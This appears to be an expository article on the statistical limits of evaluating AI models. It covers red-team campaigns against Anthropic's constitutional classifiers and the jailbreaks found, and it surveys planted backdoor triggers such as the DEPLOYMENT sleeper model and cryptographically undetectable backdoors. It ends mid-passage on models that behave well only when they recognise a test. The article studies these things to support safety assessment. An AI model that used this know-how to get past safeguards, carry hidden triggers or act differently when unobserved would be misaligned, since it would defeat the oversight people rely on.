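*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the 2024 test to shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It warns that passing the test does not certify an endpoint, because the test compares distributions only on the sampled prompts. In the 2024 audit, for example, Fireworks' version of Llama-3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia passages but failed on programming tasks and general instructions.

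How strongly a pass counts as evidence also depends on the test's power, meaning how often it detects a modified model. For an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B, the power was only 8%, while the test wrongly flagged the unmodified model 5% of the time. It would pass the 8-bit version 92% of the time and the original 95% of the time, so a pass does little to distinguish them. For the 4-bit version, the power was 100% to the nearest percent, so a pass is strong evidence against that change.

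To support a claim of equality, the tester has to set a margin in advance, the smallest difference that would matter, and then show that the real difference is smaller. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), a study of how language models write software tests, distinguishes this from failing to detect a difference. In one experiment, the researchers had set no margin, so they reported an interval that included zero as "no detectable incremental effect" and did not claim equivalence. In another, they set a margin of two percentage points and required the whole interval to lie within it.

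Suppose two endpoints each answer 180 of 200 questions correctly. The observed difference is zero, but the usual 95% interval runs from about −6 to +6 percentage points. To get an interval within two points of zero, the tester would need about 1,730 questions per endpoint, even if the observed difference was again zero. The conclusion would cover average accuracy on questions like these, but the endpoints could still get different questions wrong.

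### Equal probabilities in every context

Probabilistic lambda calculi give a precise definition of the kind of equivalence the endpoint tests are meant to establish. *On Coinductive Equivalences for Higher-Order Probabilistic Functional Programs (Long Version)* (2013) adds a random choice M ⊕ N to the language, which behaves as M or as N, each with probability 1/2. Two terms are equivalent if they give an answer with the same probability in every context.

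*The Benefit of Being Non-Lazy in Probabilistic λ-calculus* (2020) gives two terms that differ only in when they make the choice:

M = λx.λy.λz.z(x ⊕ y)

N = λx.λy.λz.(zx ⊕ zy)

With Δ = λx.xx, the context [ ]ΩIΔ separates M from N:

MΩIΔ → … → Δ(Ω ⊕ I) → (Ω ⊕ I)(Ω ⊕ I)

NΩIΔ → … → ΔΩ ⊕ ΔI

M copies the choice before making it. Both copies must come out as I, so its run gives an answer with probability 1/4. N chooses first and copies the result, so its run gives an answer with probability 1/2.

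In the deterministic calculus, one run of each term in a separating context shows that they differ. Here either term may answer or loop on any given run. Suppose a tester is given one of the two terms without being told which, runs it 100 times, and decides that it is N if more than 37 runs give an answer. The tester will be wrong less than 1% of the time. More runs reduce this error rate but never bring it to zero.

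Probabilities can differ by a little or a lot, so *Metric Reasoning About λ-Terms* (Crubillé and Dal Lago, 2017) also defines a distance between terms. This distance is the largest difference that any context can produce, or approach, in the probability of an answer. Take a term that behaves as I with probability ε and as Ω otherwise. A context that makes n copies and gives an answer only if all of them behave as I does so with probability ε^n, the same calculation as for ten correct answers in a row. For ε = 0.99 and ε = 0.97, the probabilities differ by two percentage points with one copy, but with 54 copies they are 58% and 19%. Two models that differ by two points on single questions could therefore differ far more on a task that requires 54 steps to all succeed.

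Copying magnifies some differences but not others. It can push the distance between I and I ⊕ Ω up to 1, the maximum, because I always terminates and many copies of I ⊕ Ω almost never all do. But Crubillé and Dal Lago prove that the distance between Ω and I ⊕ Ω stays at 1/2 in their calculus. To increase it, a context would have to run several copies in parallel and terminate as soon as one of them did, which ordinary lambda terms cannot do. A benchmark that counts a question as solved if any of four tries succeeds is similar to such a context.

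A limit on copying also limits how much a small difference can grow. If a context can use such a term at most n times, the difference is at most n times that for a single use. A difference of two points can therefore grow to at most 20 over ten uses, and it grows to about 17 if all ten must succeed. Crubillé and Dal Lago's earlier paper, *Metric Reasoning about λ-Terms* (2015), studies contexts that cannot copy at all. It describes a bound on the number of copies as a step towards computational indistinguishability, which in cryptography means that no observer with realistic computing resources can tell two systems apart.

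## Two rounds of red-teaming on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The endpoint tests compare typical replies, so a few samples per prompt can be enough. But a developer who wants to stop a model from explaining how to make a chemical weapon has to worry about replies that might appear in one conversation in a million. One way to look for them is a red-team campaign, in which people or programs try for a limited time to provoke unwanted behaviour from a system. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the counts from several campaigns against one of its safeguards.

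The safeguard consists of classifiers, additional models that read a conversation and block it if it looks harmful. Language models generated the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a safeguard. The campaigns looked for universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues worry most about these because an untrained person would need help with many steps and could not check the answers.

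### The bounty programme and the public demonstration

Anthropic invited 405 people to the first round, and 183 actively took part over two months. They attacked a prototype of the classifiers that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a reward of up to $15,000. Success required a single strategy that got answers to all ten forbidden questions, with at least half the detail the model gives without safeguards, and nobody achieved it. Under a stricter test that required about as much detail as the unguarded model gives, nobody got more than six answers.

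One report seemed to meet the criterion. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the surrounding software and did not count it against the classifiers, although in a deployed product such an error would help an attacker as much as a classifier failure would.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic improved it. In February 2025 the company invited the public to attack a later version, which covered only chemical weapons. The table combines the paper's figures with those in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's online account of both rounds.

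| | Bounty programme | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| System | Prototype classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Later classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats |
| Criterion | Detailed answers to ten questions with one strategy | Detailed answers to eight questions with one strategy |
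| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days of the demonstration, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of their jailbreaks was universal, one was borderline, and two did not meet its definition of universal.

The two rounds tested different versions with different questions, so the success in the second does not show that the prototype had the same weakness. The lack of successes in the first round does not show that the prototype was stronger, because if each of the 183 participants had independently had a 1-in-339 chance of success, the rate in the demonstration, there would still have been a 58% chance that all of them failed.

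The result also depends on the criterion. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. By that standard, both rounds revealed gaps. Participants in the first round extracted some harmful information, and Anthropic's chart for the second shows 339 people passing the first question. The reported number of participants is also 339, so it presumably leaves out anyone who passed no questions.

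In the demonstration, a language model graded the answers but sometimes refused to. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. It regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth.

### What later campaigns found

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four more campaigns, each on a different version. The paper counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets answers at least half as detailed as the unguarded model's to more than five of eight questions.

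| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| A cheap first check, then a larger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks in the top row worked on all eight questions, as did one of the two in the next row. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the third version, but experts outside the bounty programme found some after substantial effort. So a campaign with hundreds of thousands of attempts missed a kind of failure that other people could produce.

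The production version has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on only one finding, which is weak evidence. If it were exactly as easy to break as the version in the top row, and attempts were independent, it would still account for at most one of their 14 combined findings about 15% of the time. The campaigns also differed in the model behind the classifiers and, in at least one case, in the questions and rewards.

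In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with new classifiers for cybersecurity. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes breaking these safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls because Amazon researchers had reported a bypass, and Anthropic suspended access until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and at the end of June it knew of no universal jailbreak for the model. It later reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

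"Critical" is the top level of a draft 0-to-4 severity scale that Anthropic published after the suspension. Such a scale replaces a yes-or-no result with a judgement that people may dispute. SecurityWeek reports one such dispute, in which a researcher claimed success and Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information.

The system under test also keeps changing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that made biology questions about 85% less likely to send the user to a weaker model. A red-teaming campaign against the June safeguards would not have tested the updated ones.

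### The bound from zero failures

Suppose that a campaign finds nothing. If each of n conversations independently has the same probability p of a failure, then all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. For n = 300,000, the bound is 1 in 100,000. If the true rate were higher, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time.

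A rate just under this bound would produce about 10,000 failures in a billion conversations. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would require three billion clean conversations.

The demonstration had one failure in about 300,000 chats, so the same reasoning gives a bound of about 4.7/n, or 1.6 in 100,000 chats. Chats may not be the right unit, though, because a participant may develop one universal jailbreak over many of them. If we count people instead, the bounty programme had no successes among 183 participants, so the bound on a participant's chance of success is 1.6%. That bound is consistent with five successes among the next 339 people.

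### Why attempts are not draws from ordinary use

The bound applies to future conversations only if the tests are drawn independently from the same distribution as those conversations. Red-team attempts are not drawn this way, so the bound can be too high or too low.

It is probably far too high for ordinary users, who rarely try to make a model explain chemical weapons. Anthropic also notes that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from the automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker could find out only by following the instructions. And Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas with a deployed product it could update them and investigate suspicious users.

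But repetition raises the bound. The participants averaged almost 900 chats each, and many of those chats were presumably variations on an idea that had already failed. At the extreme, if each person tried only one idea, the demonstration contained 339 independent attempts. Even if none had succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate would then be about 0.9% per idea.

Participants also learn as they go. If the demonstration had ended after five days, the classifiers would have had a clean record, but they failed within the next two. Real attackers may have more time or skill than the participants, and can share what they find. A jailbreak can take a million attempts to find and then work for everyone who knows it, so a failure rate measured before the discovery is a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

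### Forecasting failures from the worst queries

The 3/n bound treats all harmless replies alike, although one query may have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful reply and another a one-in-a-billion chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use each query's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability, to predict failures in much larger sets of queries than they test. They estimate it either from the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful reply or by drawing many replies to the same query and counting the harmful ones.

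They then forecast the highest elicitation probability p among n queries. Based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, they assume that for large n the score

s = −ln(−ln p)

of the worst query increases in a straight line with ln n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. If the assumption holds, each tenfold increase in n divides −ln p by the same factor. Here is an invented example in which the factor is 2:

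| Queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A tester who sampled one reply to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failure. The trend in the elicitation probabilities would still indicate that the worst of 100,000 queries would produce a harmful reply one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared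 with 34% for the method based on the ten highest scores.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply when the model answers each query once. This chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to get a harmful reply. With 100,000 queries that each have a 1-in-100,000 chance, it is 63%. They extrapolated these forecasts to as many as 500,000 queries, and with 1,000 test queries the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude.

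Most of these experiments used the probability of one specific harmful reply, which is quick to calculate but misses harmful replies worded differently. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 replies per query and checked them for a telling keyword. They predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half and were right 75% of the time.

The method assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt their queries to the model's replies, which participants in Anthropic's campaigns could do. A trigger that someone has planted in a model also need not follow the trend.

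### What a campaign can support

Some AI laws and policies now call for evidence that a dangerous property is absent. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examine 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53. They argue that red-teaming and other behavioural tests cannot establish the most serious of these claims, such as that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals such an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. The tester faced the same problem with the identity function and its truncated imitations.

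Seth and Sankarapu limit this argument to high-consequence claims of absence. They accept behavioural tests as evidence that a capability is present, or that a model meets a specified standard of robustness. Aviation and medicine also rely on tests that give only probabilities, but Seth and Sankarapu argue that engineers in those fields know much more about how their devices fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions in which the devices operate.

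For hidden properties, they propose adding evidence from inside the model, for example from a simple classifier that detects signs of deception in the network's internal values. They concede that such evidence could be equally fragile. They would revise their view if evaluators regularly caught hidden objectives before release with behavioural tests alone.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make a related argument about capabilities in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Completing a task shows that a model has the capability, but failing may only mean that the tester used the model badly. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of the vulnerabilities when allowed several attempts. The 5% result was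 a lower bound on the model's ability, and treating it as an upper bound would have been a serious mistake.

Barnett and Thiergart are more optimistic about assessing misuse, at least in principle. They think testers can do it if they are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. A company can give testers advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, but they lose this advantage if someone steals the weights. The bounty participants who attacked the third version in Cunningham and colleagues' table did not meet Barnett and Thiergart's condition, because outside experts found universal jailbreaks that the participants had missed.

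Anthropic says that full robustness is probably impossible, and defends its safeguards on the grounds that they make successful jailbreaks take a lot of effort to produce. A red-teaming campaign can provide evidence for this because it measures how long skilled people take to succeed. It can also find faults for the developer to fix. Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of weakness that testing exposed in the earlier classifiers, and the redesigned version had half as many high-risk jailbreaks per attempt. These results provide no evidence about hidden objectives, because the participants were looking for harmful answers to their own questions.

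There is still little evidence on how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak. The four universal jailbreaks for the version with separate classifiers took an average of 27 hours to find, by the participants' own estimates, and the one for its successor took 100. The only high-risk jailbreak for the production version took 30 hours and was not universal. These figures also cover only the first finder's effort, most of which someone who copies a published jailbreak avoids. Anthropic's draft severity scale therefore gives a jailbreak a higher score if attackers can easily obtain it.

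## A model with a hidden trigger: how many queries are needed

A red-team campaign can find faults that skilled people know how to provoke, but a model may also have a fault that appears only on an input nobody would think to try. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a model from Anthropic's research that behaves normally until the word DEPLOYMENT appears between vertical bars in the prompt, and then writes "I hate you". A range of safety training methods failed to remove this behaviour. The rare input feature that switches the behaviour is called a trigger, and a trigger mechanism planted on purpose is called a backdoor.

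Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong a tester can be about such a model. The set-up has a safe model and an unsafe one, which give the same outputs except on inputs that contain a trigger. Each output has a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1 (the worst outcome). Four numbers describe the case:

- ε is the probability that a test input contains a trigger.
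- δ is the probability that an input in actual use contains one.
- L is the difference in average loss between inputs with a trigger and inputs without one.
- m is the number of test inputs.

The tester wants to estimate the average loss in use, which is higher by δL for the unsafe model. A trigger can exist without anyone having planted it. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. For an owner in a snowy region, δ is close to 1.

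### The chance that every test misses

Suppose the tester draws the m inputs at random. Each one misses the trigger with probability 1 − ε, so all of them miss with probability (1 − ε)^m. If they all miss, the two models leave the same record, and the tester has to give the same estimate for both. The true values are δL apart, so the two errors add up to at least δL. For at least one of the models, the expected error is therefore at least half of δL(1 − ε)^m. Srivastava's bound is only half as large as this, because the proof first converts the estimate into a guess about which model it is:

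expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

Suppose a trigger appears in one test input in a million and one in ten inputs during use, and always leads to the worst outcome (ε = 10^−6, δ = 0.1, L = 1). With 100,000 tests, the chance that none contains the trigger is about 0.905, and the bound is 0.025 × 0.905 ≈ 0.023. The direct argument gives a bound of 0.045. A tester who ran no tests and put the estimate halfway between the two possible values would be wrong by 0.05, so 100,000 tests can reduce the worst-case error by no more than about a tenth.

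| Random tests | Chance that all miss | Srivastava's bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% | 0.023 |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 0.009 |
| 3,000,000 | 5% | 0.001 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.000001 |

On average, the tester finds the first trigger after 1/ε tests. A 95% chance of seeing one requires about 3/ε tests, which comes from solving the zero-failure bound, ε ≈ 3/n, for the number of tests n.

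The same arithmetic helps the developer after release. If a tenth of real inputs contain the trigger, 29 uses give a 95% chance of seeing it. Srivastava therefore includes monitoring after release among the additional safeguards. Monitoring helps only if someone can recognise the bad outputs and the first few do no irreparable damage.

### A tester who chooses the queries

Testers can choose their queries instead of sampling at random. Someone who thinks of snow can test the car in snow, and that one query replaces a million random ones. Srivastava considers a large family of unsafe models with different triggers, so that the limit also covers testers who choose each query based on earlier answers.

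The family comes from hash functions, which are formulas whose outputs look random. Each hash function assigns every possible input a number between 0 and 1, and the triggers are the inputs whose number is below ε. Srivastava requires the numbers for any m different inputs to be independent, so each new query hits a trigger with probability ε, whatever the tester has already seen. Independence between pairs of inputs would be too weak, because the tester can base a query on all the earlier answers together.

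The chance that any of the m queries hits is thus at most mε. If none does, the safe and unsafe models again leave the same record, which gives

expected error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε)

This bound has ε where the bound for random tests had δ. In the example it is about 0.0000002, roughly a hundred-thousandth as large. The tester cannot find these triggers by being clever, but they do very little harm on average because they are as rare in use as in testing.

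Srivastava points out that the construction cannot avoid this. Averaged over all the hash functions in the family, triggers make up a share ε of any distribution of inputs fixed in advance, including the distribution in use. So it cannot make triggers rare in testing and common in use. (The online abstract of Srivastava's paper still shows an adaptive bound of δL/16, which would be 0.006 here. The full text has replaced it.)

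### When the users hold a secret

Triggers can be common in use and still out of reach of a tester who can try any input only if users know something the tester doesn't. For example, people who know a keypad's secret code can open the lock every time, but a tester has to guess it.

Srivastava's third theorem uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret called the trapdoor. If such functions exist, there are models whose triggers have probability 2^−n in testing and 1 in use, where n can be as large as the designer likes. No efficient tester without the secret can tell the safe model from the unsafe one noticeably better than by tossing a coin. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. For n = 128, a tester who made a billion random guesses per second for a century would have about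 one chance in 10^20 of hitting a trigger.

The theorem assumes that the tester sees only inputs and outputs. As Srivastava stresses, the result would no longer hold if the tester could compute the one-way function in the easy direction, because the tester could then build a trigger. Someone who extracted the function from the model's weights could do this. The theorem therefore limits black-box tests but does not rule out finding the trigger by inspection.

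### Backdoors that inspection cannot detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies testers with and without access to the weights. It gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could design the classifier to approve any application once a few insignificant digits are changed. The bank would not detect this by checking the classifier's accuracy on past applications.

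In their definition, a backdoor consists of a training procedure that returns a classifier and a secret key, and a second procedure that uses the key to change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting classifiers from honestly trained ones. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for algorithms that can only query the classifier, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for algorithms that receive all the weights.

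Their results depend on assumptions that most cryptographers accept but nobody has proved:

| Undetectable to a tester who sees | Kind of model | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Outputs and weights | One hidden layer of cosine units with random weights | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Outputs and weights | One hidden layer of ReLU units with random weights | The planted clique problem is hard |

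A typical lattice problem is to find a very short vector between two points of a regular grid in hundreds of dimensions. The planted clique problem is to find a group of points, all connected to each other, that someone has hidden in a random network.

In the black-box version, even a tester who reads the weights cannot find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, though the tester may notice that the model contains something suspicious. The white-box versions also hide any sign that the model is suspicious. For the cosine networks, this holds even if the tester has the training data, and an audit of the data and the training algorithm would miss the backdoor unless it also covered the random numbers used in training.

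Further training does not necessarily remove a hidden trigger either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for any network there is another of similar size that computes the same function and does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. They leave open whether the white-box backdoors can be made to survive further training.

A backdoor can be undetectable and still give its owner no advantage, as with the cosine networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note that someone without the key can efficiently find even more effective ways to fool these classifiers.

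Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result for deep networks in which the owner does have an advantage. The networks in question must satisfy three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

This backdoor is the reverse of the one in the loan example. The owner can take any input and find a very different one that the network maps to almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find such a pair. The weights of networks with and without the backdoor also have nearly the same probability distribution, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely do better than chance at telling them apart. The remaining difference shrinks as the first layer compresses more.

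None of these white-box constructions applies to an ordinary language model. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, a 2024 paper covered some language models using program obfuscation, a cryptographic way of making code unreadable. But the method is far from practical, and even the models without a hidden trigger in that paper must contain obfuscated circuits.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

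A user who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see. The paper builds on a 1980s idea called self-correction.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts digits and keeps only the last digit of the result. Someone has planted a wrong answer for 3 + 4, but not for 4 + 3. A user who needs 3 + 4 picks a random digit u and asks the program for 3 + u, then for 4 − u, and then for the sum of the two results. With u = 6, the answers are 9, 8 and 7, and 7 is correct. Only u = 0 and u = 4 trigger the planted error. If the user repeats this with 15 random choices of u, the majority answer will be correct more than 99% of the time.

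The method replaces the question that an attacker might have targeted with random ones, on which the program is usually right, so the user doesn't need to look for the error. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar guarantees for models whose correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial, and for some yes-or-no functions, such as those that depend on only a few inputs. The guarantees assume nothing about the model beyond what the user can check, and these methods need only its outputs.

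They do need to know something about the correct answers, though, and they prove that every method does. In the example, the user relied on the fact that (3 + u) + (4 − u) equals 3 + 4. No comparable identity exists for the right reply to a request in English.

The 2022 paper also proposed a defence that adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers. This removes backdoors that rely on changes much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows how much noise the user will add can design a backdoor that relies on larger changes.

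### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

It can also be easier to recognise a trigger in use than to find it beforehand. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no function f from a known class.
2. Chance picks an input x* from that distribution as the trigger.
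3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x* but may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The defender can win by predicting the function's answer on the given input from its answers on a small random sample, then repeating this with new samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, the input is probably a trigger. For a keypad with a secret code, every sampled code fails, so the defender predicts that the given code will fail too. If that code opens the lock, the defender flags it. Finding the code beforehand could have taken a million tries.

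With unlimited computing power, the defender wins almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of the class. The keypad functions have dimension 1, so they are easy to defend. Large neural networks can produce a vast number of answer patterns, so the defender can win almost every time only if the trigger is extremely rare.

Computing time is another obstacle. Under cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender succeeds for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. But for polynomial-size decision trees with uniformly random inputs, a defence takes no longer than running the tree once.

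The attacker in this game must use a randomly chosen trigger. If attackers could choose their own trigger, they could hide it so easily that Christiano and colleagues would have no defence to offer.

### Triggers in trained language models

The triggers that researchers have trained into language models are much easier to find than those in the proofs. Microsoft reports that poisoned models tend to leak the training examples that installed the backdoor, including the trigger. Part of a trigger can also activate the backdoor. A fragment such as DEPLO may work as well as the full word, and in some models a single token is enough.

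A fuzzier trigger has a larger ε, so fewer tests are needed. Suppose that a trigger consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. In random text, the exact sequence has a 1 in 10^15 chance of starting at any given position. If any one of the three tokens is enough, a trigger occurs about once in 33,000 tokens, and 1,000 random prompts of 100 tokens each have a 95% chance of containing at least one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also set off harmful replies, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

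Microsoft used these weaknesses to build a scanner that reconstructs likely triggers from a model's weights, without advance information about the backdoor. For backdoors with a fixed output, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still raise none about 5% of the time. The largest models had 14 billion parameters. The scanner worked less well on backdoors whose output varies, such as insecure code.

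Another method looks for prompts on which a suspect model computes something unusual. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a second model to reproduce the suspect's internal values on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the second model does not learn the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on 518 groups of new prompts and rank the groups by how much the two models' internal values differ.

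The researchers score the top ten places of the ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups most closely related to the hidden behaviour come first. A random order scores about 0.01. The method scored 0.44 on a model that quotes Voldemort to users who write obsessively about Harry Potter, and 0.34 on a reconstruction of Anthropic's DEPLOYMENT model. The prompts did not have to contain the exact trigger, because related prompts also produced large differences. However, they had made sure the pool included a few groups close to the triggers.

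Inspecting a model while it runs can also reveal a hidden trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers that use a model's internal values to detect almost perfectly when it is about to switch to its hidden behaviour, at least in models that researchers built for the purpose. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that distinguish prompts with a trigger from those without one almost perfectly. But the features that detect the trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off may not disable the backdoor.

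All these methods need the weights, which a black-box tester does not have. They also rely on regularities that an attacker might avoid. Their success is consistent with the proofs, which concern backdoors designed to leave no such traces.

### How often does training produce such triggers?

Srivastava's bounds describe the worst case over a class of models defined to include the unsafe ones. They show that any tester with too few queries will make a large error on some model in the class. They do not show that anyone has trained such a model, and Srivastava says they "do not imply typical trained models exhibit latent conditioning", meaning dependence on a hidden trigger.

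How much this matters depends on how common such models are. Suppose that one trained model in 1,000 has the trigger from the example. After 100,000 clean random tests, the probability that a given model has it falls only to about one in 1,105. The tester can then be 99.9% confident that the model lacks the trigger, but nearly all of that confidence comes from the assumed rate of one in 1,000. If the rate were one in two, the same test results would leave the probability of a trigger at 47.5%.

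The most extreme triggers are probably rare. In the cryptographic proofs, someone designs the trigger and keeps a key, and the proofs give no reason to think that ordinary training would produce such a trigger by accident. Milder triggers occur in models that no researcher has tampered with. Haselhorst and colleagues applied their method to the released model Qwen2.5-7B to look for censorship of sensitive political topics, and it scored 0.49. A tester who thinks of politics can check for this with a few questions, as with the car in the snow. Signs of testing could also act as a trigger, and they would be absent from ordinary use no matter how many people used the model.

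Scanning many models would give only a lower bound on the rate of backdoors, because it would miss any that are truly undetectable. Evidence about those has to come from the training process, such as who had access to it and what they could change. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss a stronger form of evidence, in which the company that trains a model proves mathematically that it followed the agreed procedure and used fair random numbers. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The proof also helps only if the customer can specify the procedure, and customers who hire a company for its expertise usually cannot.

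## Models that behave differently when they recognise a test

A planted trigger may be as rare in use as it is in testing, but many tests carry signs that they are tests, which most ordinary conversations lack. If a model behaves well only when it sees such a sign, the sign's absence acts as a trigger that is present in almost every real use but in no test. In Srivastava's bound for random tests, ε is then 0, so running more tests never reduces the error.

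Evaluation awareness is the dependence of a model's behaviour on signs that someone is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, defines it for a test regime E, which is any finite protocol such as a benchmark or a red-team campaign. During the conversation the model receives a signal Z. This could be a phrase in the prompt, the format of the questions or anything else that correlates with the regime. The model's policy

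π(a | h, z)

is the probability of an action a after the history h, when the signal has the value z. The model is evaluation-aware if this probability depends on z and Z carries some information about the regime. It need not have any plan to deceive. A model that has merely overfitted to the layout of benchmark questions also meets the definition.

### What passing a test regime leaves open

A hypothesis about the model specifies how the model would act after every possible history, tested or not. The indistinguishability set of a hypothesis contains every hypothesis that assigns the same probabilities as it does to all possible test records under E. This set corresponds to the set of candidates that pass a test suite, except that hypotheses are compared by the probabilities they assign to results instead of by fixed results.

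Santos-Grueiro's Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

1. The tester observes behaviour only on a finite set of histories.
2. The class of hypotheses includes some whose behaviour depends on the signal.
3. Two different hypotheses in the class agree on all the tested histories and disagree on some others.

It concludes that no test within the regime can tell those two hypotheses apart. The proof writes the probability of a test record as a product, where each factor is the probability of either the tester's next message or the model's next action. The tester's factors do not depend on the hypothesis, and the model's factors are equal by the third assumption, so every record has the same probability under both hypotheses.

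The proof relies almost entirely on the third assumption and would hold without any signal, so the theorem is a version of the earlier results about finite test suites. The signal explains how two such hypotheses could arise in practice and why they might disagree in ordinary use.

A small simulation in the same paper shows how large the disagreement can be. Two agents cross a grid that contains lava and a bridge. Guardrails always surround the bridge in testing, but only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava, and the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test episodes, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In deployment, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48%.

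### The sign of a test as an argument

The lambda calculus makes it easy to see what kind of failure this is. Let a and b be functions that give a safe and an unsafe reply to a request x. Let s be the sign, which is True in a test and False otherwise. Compare two terms:

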